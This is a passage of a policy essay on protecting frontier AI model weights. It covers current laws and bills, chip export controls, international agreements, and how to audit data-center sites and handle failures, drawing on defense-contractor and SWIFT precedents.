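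Under HIPAA, the worst offenders can go to prison, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of breaches affecting more than 500 people, which critics call the "wall of shame". But an organization has little reason to fear these penalties if it doesn't expect to be inspected.

A regulator for frontier AI would have far fewer places to visit. If five developers each had eight sites like Larkfield's, 60 investigators would outnumber the 40 sites, but the investigators would need scarce skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, argues that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a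 new industry of private assessors.

### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues offer four ways to govern AI security and rate each one. The last column reverses their rating for "minimizes industry burden", so a high rating appears as a low burden.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
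| Authorization of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments about hypothetical regimes. The researchers couldn't establish which existing regimes produced the best security, because too little data is public. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom were current employees of AI companies. Each model's security rating also matches its compliance rating, which suggests that both mostly reflect how much compulsion the model involves.

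The main argument for the industry model is that engineers at AI companies know which measures stop attacks and which only add work. Companies may also follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. Mitch and colleagues accept both points, but an industry body that needs volunteers can't require much. They recommend choosing a model according to the danger. Strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, while a lighter model may do if the risk is more modest.

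Binding rules also need continued support from legislators. The US rules for chemical plants were binding, but reviewers found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. Congress then let the legal authority for the rules expire in 2023, so the agency in charge could no longer enforce them.

RAND's government-enforced model is closest to the compromise suggested earlier for choosing a level. A regulator in the Commerce Department would set detailed baseline controls at about SL3, plus broader goals at SL3 and SL4 for the riskiest developers. The regulator could halt training at a developer that repeatedly or severely broke the rules.

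The model identifies the riskiest developers by the computing power used in training, with the top tier starting above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts, but the right threshold changes over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a tenth of that in a little over two years. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects such thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few most advanced systems. Raising them keeps the burden small, but it would exempt sites holding models that are no longer the most advanced but still dangerous to lose.

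### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York sets a numbered security level for AI sites. Existing rules mostly require developers to choose their own protections and describe them.

| Law | Status | Requirement on securing weights | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
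| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish a framework that describes their cybersecurity practices | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in one account |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" could mean. A developer that signs the code sets a security goal naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly the SL3 class. The code lists measures including encryption, confidential computing, and a register of every device and location that stores the weights, but a developer may use others that achieve the same aim.

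Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way, so a developer that declines, as Meta did in 2025, has to show by other means that its security is adequate. The Act covers models on the EU market wherever they were trained, so it can apply to a cluster in Texas. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside Europe.

California's SB 53 requires less, because a developer can violate it by failing to follow its own published framework but decides how demanding that framework is. The law therefore holds each company to its own floor rather than to a common one. Davis Polk points out that the New York law is similar, since both require large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, so other places may copy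 the same weakness. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements its law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York may go further, because the RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. The department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and may seek a similar role in AI. If the Act allows it, the department could use that experience to turn a duty to describe security into more specific requirements.

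The laws also differ on when a developer has to report a theft. Signatories of the EU code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy who copied a model would usually not trigger that duty. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

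It isn't clear that the American fines would change a company's decision. In the earlier example of two owners, each could save up to $30 million by not investing in security. If a regulator had a one-in-three chance of catching an owner that didn't invest, the fine would have to exceed $90 million to outweigh that saving. At $1 million per violation, California would need to prove more than 90 violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that earlier versions of the New York bill had fines starting at $10 million and $30 million, which negotiators cut to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

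RAND's proposed penalties are much larger. A critical violation would cost $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million for every day it continued, so the total would reach $90 million after 16 days. But RAND also suggests limiting total fines to a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. Under a 2% limit, a company with revenue below $4.5 billion could never owe $90 million, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger rival's.

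All three laws are aimed at developers, but other companies own many of the sites. A law that makes Larkfield responsible for its weights gives it a reason to put strict terms in its contract with the cloud company, but the regulator may have no direct power over that company. A security floor statute would work better if it bound both developers and site owners.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

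- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations but contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the evaluators would test them before the company used them internally as well as before release.

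As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills deal mainly with what models can do and when companies may use them. A thief can take a checkpoint months before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would not protect it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer because it covers internal use, but it would help secure the weights only if the government's standards included site security. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the rate the UK government estimates, AI capabilities would double at least four times in that period.

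The original FRONTIER Act, from July, had stronger powers in some respects. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would have let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the bill would also have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

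Any bill that doesn't pass by early January expires with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a president who favors self-policing could still veto a bill. For now, a US developer's binding duties come mainly from the states. Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

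### The AI Diffusion Rule and chip exports

Export controls give the US government influence over sites that its domestic laws can't easily reach. A foreign company that wants a large number of advanced American chips may need a license, and the government can make good security a condition of granting it.

The Commerce Department tried to do this worldwide in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from importing them. For all other countries, the rule limited how much computing power companies could import.

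A company could get more chips by becoming a validated end user, a buyer the department had approved in advance. Its data centers then had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. The cybersecurity conditions used FedRAMP's strictest baseline as a reference. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It was the closest any government had come to a worldwide security floor for AI sites, because a company that wanted to build at scale in most of the world would have had to meet its conditions.

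Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The decision dropped the security conditions along with the import limits, although a government could have kept the conditions and dropped only the limits.

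The administration then negotiated with buyers and countries individually. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement didn't list those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they protect model weights or mainly stop the chips from reaching China. A site could account for every chip and still store model weights insecurely.

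Individual licenses let officials adapt the conditions to each site, and the threat of losing future chips gives a buyer a strong reason to comply while it is still expanding. That threat weakens once the chips are installed. License conditions that are kept private can't serve as a common floor, because other operators don't know what to match. IAPS recommends a public standard partly so that governments can use it in export and purchasing rules. It also suggests using licenses to discourage foreign data centers from buying critical components from China.

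Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Trump administration lifted controls it had placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a standoff described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since urged Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) quotes him as also wanting "strong security to protect model weights". Stricter limits on sales would reduce the number of foreign sites that could run a stolen model, but only security conditions would make it harder to steal models from the remaining sites.

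### Common standards among several countries

A developer with sites in several countries could train its models in the country with the weakest rules, so under some proposals governments would adopt a common floor. In the UK, a House of Commons committee wants an international convention on AI and a regulator with the power to pause risky training. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation with the country's AI Security Institute wasn't enough, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

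Belfield borrows a more detailed plan from nuclear arms control. Companies would first tell their own governments how they protect their weights, and governments would gradually make the requirements stricter. An International AI Agency would then develop common safeguards and check whether each country's system met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

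The threat to withhold chips could work because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The plan would be much less effective against a country that learned to make its own chips. Belfield also concedes that it becomes less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training let developers do without huge concentrations of chips.

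He suggests another route for allies, a US-led partnership that would train frontier models at shared, heavily protected facilities. This would reduce the number of sites and make them more secure. It would also put the partners' most valuable models in a few places, which their enemies would then try hardest to break into.

The main objection to any such agreement is that governments won't open sensitive sites to each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that foreign inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but they expect political resistance to the access this requires. A security inspection would be more intrusive than a chip count. To judge whether a site could resist a spy, an inspector would need to study its network, guards and known weaknesses, and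 that information would also help the inspector's own government break in. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart co-wrote, would let most of a site's own employees into its most sensitive rooms only with an escort.

Technology could replace some site visits. Future chips could prove their approximate location remotely, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location, and knowing where a chip is doesn't show how secure the building is. Some methods for checking how a country uses its chips need a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

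Allies could avoid most foreign visits by agreeing on one standard and accepting each other's assessments. Each country would inspect its own sites, and the others would review its methods and train with its assessors at a facility that holds nothing secret. A government may be too generous when it assesses its own sites, as the Pentagon found its contractors were when they assessed themselves. Countries that already share intelligence have some protection against this, because their partners can withdraw cooperation.

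Rivals have more complicated interests. The United States and China would each benefit if the other's developers kept dangerous models away from criminals, but each country's spies might prefer the other's sites to stay vulnerable. The two might find it easier to agree on a floor at SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders, than on one meant to keep each other out. Even then, each would have to accept much weaker proof of compliance than it would demand from a company at home.

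Scher and Thiergart also consider whether the United States could do without an agreement on AI development. If export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead, domestic law might be enough to control frontier AI, at least in the short term. This approach would require American sites to withstand foreign intelligence agencies, and in December 2026 two leading American developers were still at or slightly below SL3.

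## Auditing every site and dealing with those that fail

Larkfield's contracts let it inspect its operators' sites, but it still needs an assessor to check whether each site meets the floor. It also has to decide in advance what happens to a site that fails, because the assessor may discover the failure during a training run that costs millions of dollars a day.

### The steps of an audit

Some evidence about a site deserves more trust than the rest. DIBCAC (2020), the US Defense Department's center for assessing contractors, places basic confidence in a contractor's self-assessment and medium confidence in a review of the contractor's documents. It reserves high confidence for assessments in which its staff also observe the contractor directly. An audit of an AI site can follow the same progression, then add tests and monitoring.

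| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss | Timing at a site that changes weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The operator lists the models, copies and connections at the site | Which level the site has to meet | Copies that nobody declared | At every change in what the site holds or can reach |
| 2. Self-assessment | The operator answers each requirement and signs | Gaps the operator knows about and admits | Gaps it hides or hasn't noticed | Every quarter |
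| 3. Document review | The assessor reads network plans, access lists and subcontracts | Whether the design would meet the floor | Whether anyone built it that way | Before first use and after each redesign |
| 4. Inspection | The assessor visits, asks questions and watches staff work | Whether the controls work that day | What staff do on other days | Every year, plus surprise visits |
| 5. Penetration and theft-simulation tests | Testers try to break in and take a dummy file | A route that works, and how fast staff react | Routes the testers didn't try | Every quarter and after major changes |
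| 6. Continuous monitoring | Software reports settings, logins and outgoing data | Many faults within minutes | Doors, people and unmonitored machines | Always |
| 7. Renewal | The assessor reviews the year's evidence and repeats steps 3 to 5 | Whether old faults stayed fixed | Anything that breaks the next day | Every year |

In the government regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, inspectors would interview developers and executives as well as security staff, walk through processes such as the training pipeline, and compare what they saw with the site's written plan. At a data center, they would need to cover all four zones in Guo and Tomlinson's draft. The management zone needs particular care because it also runs the site's auditing and monitoring. An intruder who controlled it could give inspectors false records, as the DigiNotar intruder tampered with that company's logs. The site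 should therefore immediately copy each log entry to a machine that its own administrators can't alter.

A theft simulation goes further than an ordinary penetration test, which may end once the testers have broken in. The testers put a file of random numbers, as big as a real checkpoint, where the weights are stored and try to get it out of the building. The site passes only if its staff notice and cut the connection before the copy is complete. At 5 gigabits per second, a compressed half-terabyte model can be copied out in 13 minutes, so a team that takes 20 minutes to react fails.

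A data center that adds racks and updates firmware every week soon stops resembling the one the assessor inspected. Suppose a site makes ten changes a week and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a requirement. After a year, the chance that at least one change has done so is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or 41%. After three years, it is 79%. Registration and monitoring can keep up with weekly changes, but a yearly visit can't. Larkfield should therefore have the assessor examine how the operator makes changes, and require a test of each change before it reaches any machine that can read the weights.

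The Pentagon has run into the same difficulty with its contractor certification program, which relies on assessments every three years. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the program to be more dynamic and rely less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

### Why the worst site decides the result

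Suppose a developer has 20 sites, two of them below the minimum standard, and an assessor inspects five at random. The chance that the first failing site is not inspected is 15/20, and if it is not, the chance that the second is also missed is 14/19. The assessor therefore has about a 55% chance of missing both and a 45% chance of finding at least one.

| Sites inspected, out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one failing site | Chance of finding both |
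|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 15 | 95% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that an inspection always spots a failing site, so the real chances are lower. Finding only one of the two failing sites isn't enough, since a thief can use the other.

Choosing sites by risk works better if the ranking is good. If each failing site has an independent 60% chance of being among the five that look riskiest, the assessor has an 84% chance of inspecting at least one. But the ranking depends on what operators have declared. Larkfield's research office officially held no weights, so it would have ranked near the bottom every year while the old checkpoint stayed on its test server. An assessor who can't visit every site should choose some at random from the full list, including sites that supposedly hold no weights.

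For frontier AI, inspecting every site that could expose the weights looks feasible. In the earlier example, five developers have eight sites each. If four people spend three weeks a year inspecting each site, all 40 sites would take 480 person-weeks a year, the work of about ten full-time assessors.

An average score can hide a developer's weakest site. The Pentagon scores contractors against 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. Suppose a developer's 20 sites were scored this way, and 19 scored 110 while the last scored −142, a score one real contractor received. The average would be 97. A developer with 90 at every site would have a lower average but probably much better protection.

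Scores also hide weaknesses within a site. A site with no multifactor authentication loses only five points, so it can still score 105. Larkfield should report the lowest score at any site and list the requirements that site failed.

### Self-assessment by US defense contractors

Since 2017, US contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information have had to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171.

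The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) first showed how unreliable contractors' self-assessments were. It found deficiencies at all nine contractors whose controls it assessed from its main sample. The auditors had picked 26 of 12,075 contractors, but 17 dropped out because their contracts had expired, they held no controlled unclassified information, or they kept it on government systems. The department didn't know which contractors held its information, or how much, so it lacked the inventory an audit has to start from.

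A second review, in 2022, found violations at all ten research contractors it covered, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Some of the faults were basic. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that four contractors didn't disable accounts after long inactivity and five didn't use automated controls to restrict removable media. The latter fault would be serious at an AI site, because a frontier model fits on a few portable drives.

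Neither result gives a failure rate for all contractors. The auditors didn't choose the 2019 sample statistically, and a deficiency doesn't mean anyone broke in. Still, 19 out of 19 is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-assessment was working.

The contractor that scored −142, MORSECORP of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not update the reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. These facts come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and the company admitted them. The whistleblower who sued received $851,000 of the settlement. A gap of 246 points is unlikely to be typical, but the reported score gave no sign of it.

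More recent surveys suggest that contractors doubt their own scores. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a survey of 302 contractors, described in MeriTalk's *Study* (2026). The average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. Of those that had undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had hired help to prepare. The security vendor Kiteworks surveyed 273 contractors and found that 96% were confident their score would survive a review. Only 60% had a current score on file, according to MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance*. Both companies profit when contractors worry about compliance, so the audits are better evidence.

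### The paused certification program

The Pentagon's remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), was due to require outside assessments for certain contracts from November 10, 2026. The department suspended that requirement on July 13 and, in a September 3 memo, told contracting officers to remove it from contracts but keep self-assessments, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports.

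Cost was the main reason. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000, but CSIS notes that some critics had conflated the cost of the audit with the larger cost of meeting requirements that were already binding.

Assessors were also scarce. By late 2025 there were 633 certified assessors at 92 organizations, while ExecutiveGov put the number of contractors needing certification at about 80,000, or about 126 for every assessor. The number of organizations had grown to 103 by May 2026. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes an industry executive who estimated that only about 1% of the contractors that needed the certificate had it.

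The pause has had a modest effect so far. In a survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out these assessments, 21.9% of organizations had delayed certification or significantly slowed their work towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

A few dozen AI sites wouldn't face the same shortage of assessors, at least in numbers, and a $31,000 fee is trivial compared with the cost of a training cluster. AI developers also employ better engineers than a five-person parts supplier can. But their networks change faster and the requirements are harder, so there is no good reason to expect their self-assessments to be more accurate. The contractors' complaints about scope also apply to AI sites. They told Congress in November that unclear marking of sensitive data made them protect whole systems because of a few files. A minimum standard for AI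 sites similarly needs to define precisely what counts as a copy of the weights, including whether compressed and partial copies count.

### SWIFT and the Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks use the SWIFT network to send each other payment instructions. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders for nearly $1 billion. The Fed carried out five. Bangladesh's central bank recovered $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of that disappeared. One member's poorly protected computers let the thieves send these orders without breaking into SWIFT's central network.

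SWIFT responded by setting a minimum standard for all its members. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones, and told every member to report by the end of the year how far it complied. SWIFT announced that 89% had reported by the deadline and that these members accounted for more than 99% of its traffic. The traffic figure is weak reassurance, because attackers can still get in through a member that sends few messages. Both figures also count every member that reported, whether or not its report was true.

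From 2021 SWIFT required an independent assessment to support every answer. A bank may use its own internal auditors if they are separate from the staff who run the system. Members can ask to see each other's results, and SWIFT can tell a bank's regulator if the bank falls short.

AI developers could copy that openness among themselves, for example by refusing to rent space at a site whose owner won't share its results. SWIFT relied on its members' own answers for four years, which would be too risky for AI developers. A bank usually discovers a theft within days because money is missing, and the investigation then exposes any false answer. A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and Larkfield therefore needs outside checks from the start.

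### Choosing an assessor

An assessor that the site selects and pays knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Larkfield can remove some of that pressure by hiring the assessor itself and charging the operators for it. But Larkfield also wants its training run to finish on time, and it is itself being inspected at the research office. It would be better for all developers to pay for assessments through a common fund, and for an independent body to assign assessors by lot and send a second team to repeat some of the inspections.

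Mitch and colleagues found that assessors in many regimes also help companies interpret the requirements and close gaps, which is useful when the rules are new. However, an assessor who has designed a control will be reluctant to fail it, so Larkfield should get its advice from a firm other than its assessor.

Few private firms can imitate a leading intelligence agency, and the CMMC program splits assessments accordingly. Private organizations assess contractors at its middle level, and DIBCAC assesses those at the top level. The extra requirements at the top are meant to stop advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who often work for states. An AI floor could use private assessors at SL3 and government teams at SL4. Mitch and colleagues suggest testers from the NSA or from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, who already serve defense contractors for free. At Larkfield's serving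 site abroad, the landlord or the local government might refuse entry to a US intelligence agency. An allied agency would then have to run the tests, or Larkfield would have to keep its SL4 models elsewhere.

Someone also has to check the assessors. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon withdraw authorization from any assessment firm whose quality control leads weren't certified, until the firm proved they were. It also wanted the accreditation body to verify from employment records that certified assessors worked for the firms that listed them.

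An honest and skilled assessor can still become the weakest link, because after a few audits it has network plans and lists of unrepaired faults for many sites. Larkfield should therefore add the assessor's offices to its inventory. The Pentagon takes a similar precaution. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how DIBCAC assesses the computer systems of private assessment organizations before they can join the program. Larkfield can also limit what could be stolen from the assessor by having its staff work on the site's own equipment, leave detailed findings there and take away only a result. Assessors never need to open the weights, and no member of the team needs to see the whole site.

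### Attestation as evidence

Attestation, a chip's signed proof of its identity and software, lets an assessor check part of a site without entering it. It also suits a site that changes weekly, because the assessor can repeat the check every hour.

The assessor should treat a batch of chips the way it treats a group of sites. If 9,990 of 10,000 chips pass, the assessor should focus on the ten that fail, and the key server should not give them the weights. The server's log is also useful evidence because it records every chip that has received a key. Larkfield's inventory is wrong if the log contains a chip that isn't on it.

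Chip attestation can't detect an unlocked door, a bribed technician or an unencrypted copy on an ordinary disk, and current chips have the weaknesses described earlier. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible improvement, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could take snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. For now, attestation can reduce the number of visits at an SL3 site, but at SL4 it should only supplement them.

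### What happens when a site fails

Suppose an assessor finds that one administrator at Larkfield's training cluster can copy checkpoints through the backup system without a second person's approval. Larkfield and the cloud company would then take these steps:

1. They close the route the same day by shutting off the backup system's connection, and search the transfer records for copies that have already left.
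2. They set a deadline for a permanent repair. Mitch and colleagues suggest 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones, with monthly progress meetings. For a 30-day deadline, weekly meetings would make more sense.
3. They agree on a substitute control for the meantime, such as a nightly backup that two people carry out together. The payment card standard accepts substitutes if the company can show that they achieve the same objective. Larkfield's assessor should test this one before anyone relies on it.
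4. If the company misses the deadline, Larkfield moves the weights. It copies the latest checkpoint to a site that meets the floor, confirms that the copy is intact, and stops its key server from releasing keys to the failed site. The assessor then watches the operator erase the remaining copies.
5. Larkfield replaces every secret the failed site knew, including encryption keys, the keys that sign code and checkpoints, and passwords that work elsewhere.
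6. They disconnect the site from all the others, including through the management network and contractors' logins. A tester inside the failed site then tries to reach the rest.
7. The site returns only after a full inspection, since the fault that the assessor found may not be the only one.

New keys don't protect a checkpoint if a thief already has both the checkpoint and its old key. Larkfield should also distrust checkpoints the failed site signed after its last clean inspection, because an intruder with the signing key could have altered them.

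Evidence of an intruder changes the timetable. Larkfield should then disconnect the site immediately and negotiate about deadlines later.

### The price of an exception

Disconnecting a training cluster is expensive. Suppose Larkfield's cluster has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day in total. Stopping it for a 30-day repair would waste $144 million of computing time. Suppose also that running with the fault adds 10 percentage points to the annual chance of a theft, or about 0.8 points over 30 days. A theft would cost Larkfield $5 billion in this example.

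| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stop the cluster for 30 days | $144 million |
| Keep running for 30 days, counting Larkfield's expected loss | $41 million |
| Keep running for 30 days, counting $20 billion of harm to outsiders as well | $205 million |
| Keep running for a year, counting Larkfield's expected loss | $500 million |

Larkfield would grant itself an exception, since $41 million is less than $144 million. Anyone who also counted the harm to outsiders would stop the cluster. The person who approves exceptions should therefore not be responsible for the training schedule.

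Exceptions can also hurt Larkfield itself. If the repair takes longer than about 105 days, Larkfield's expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping. Each 30-day renewal looks cheaper than stopping, but a year of renewals costs Larkfield more than three times as much as the stoppage. An exception should therefore have an end date and be renewable only once, and the site should count as failing while the exception lasts.

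Larkfield could also make disconnection cheaper by training on eight equal clusters with a method that keeps going when one drops out. Losing one cluster would then cost about $600,000 a day, or $18 million over 30 days. That is less than the $41 million expected loss, so Larkfield would have a financial reason to disconnect a failed cluster without being told to. The drawback is that eight sites would hold full copies of the weights instead of one.

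The Pentagon's experience shows how exceptions to a rule can end up applying to everyone. Officials told GAO that leaders could issue waivers if problems such as a shortage of assessors became serious. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't solve those problems and that frequent use could undermine the program. Four months later the department paused outside assessments for everyone. A regulator for AI sites could face the same pressure if several clusters failed at once, so it should publish how many exceptions are in force and how long they have lasted.

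### Signs of a floor met only on paper

Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a recent case in which the government alleged no particular data breach. The Justice Department accused ILC Dover and a related company of lacking required security plans, failing to carry out corrective plans, submitting inaccurate assessments and storing defense data with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard. An assessor could look for similar signs at an AI site:

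- The site has no current plan of its network, or the plan omits machines that appear in the key server's log.
- The same fault turns up in successive audits, each time with a new repair date.
- The site's score improves although nobody can name a change that improved it, or stays the same after an outsider reports a serious fault.
- Most of the records date from the week before the inspection.
- Managers describe a control, but the staff who should use it can't demonstrate it.
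- The operator assumes that its email host, cloud provider or repair contractor meets the floor and has never asked for proof.
- The list of covered systems shrinks shortly before each audit.
- Staff get advance warning of every theft simulation.

These are good reasons for a surprise visit, though none of them proves that a site is insecure, and an honest operator may have an innocent explanation for one or two. Larkfield should also give employees a confidential way to contact the assessor. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and a whistleblower's lawsuit brought the false score at MORSECORP to court.
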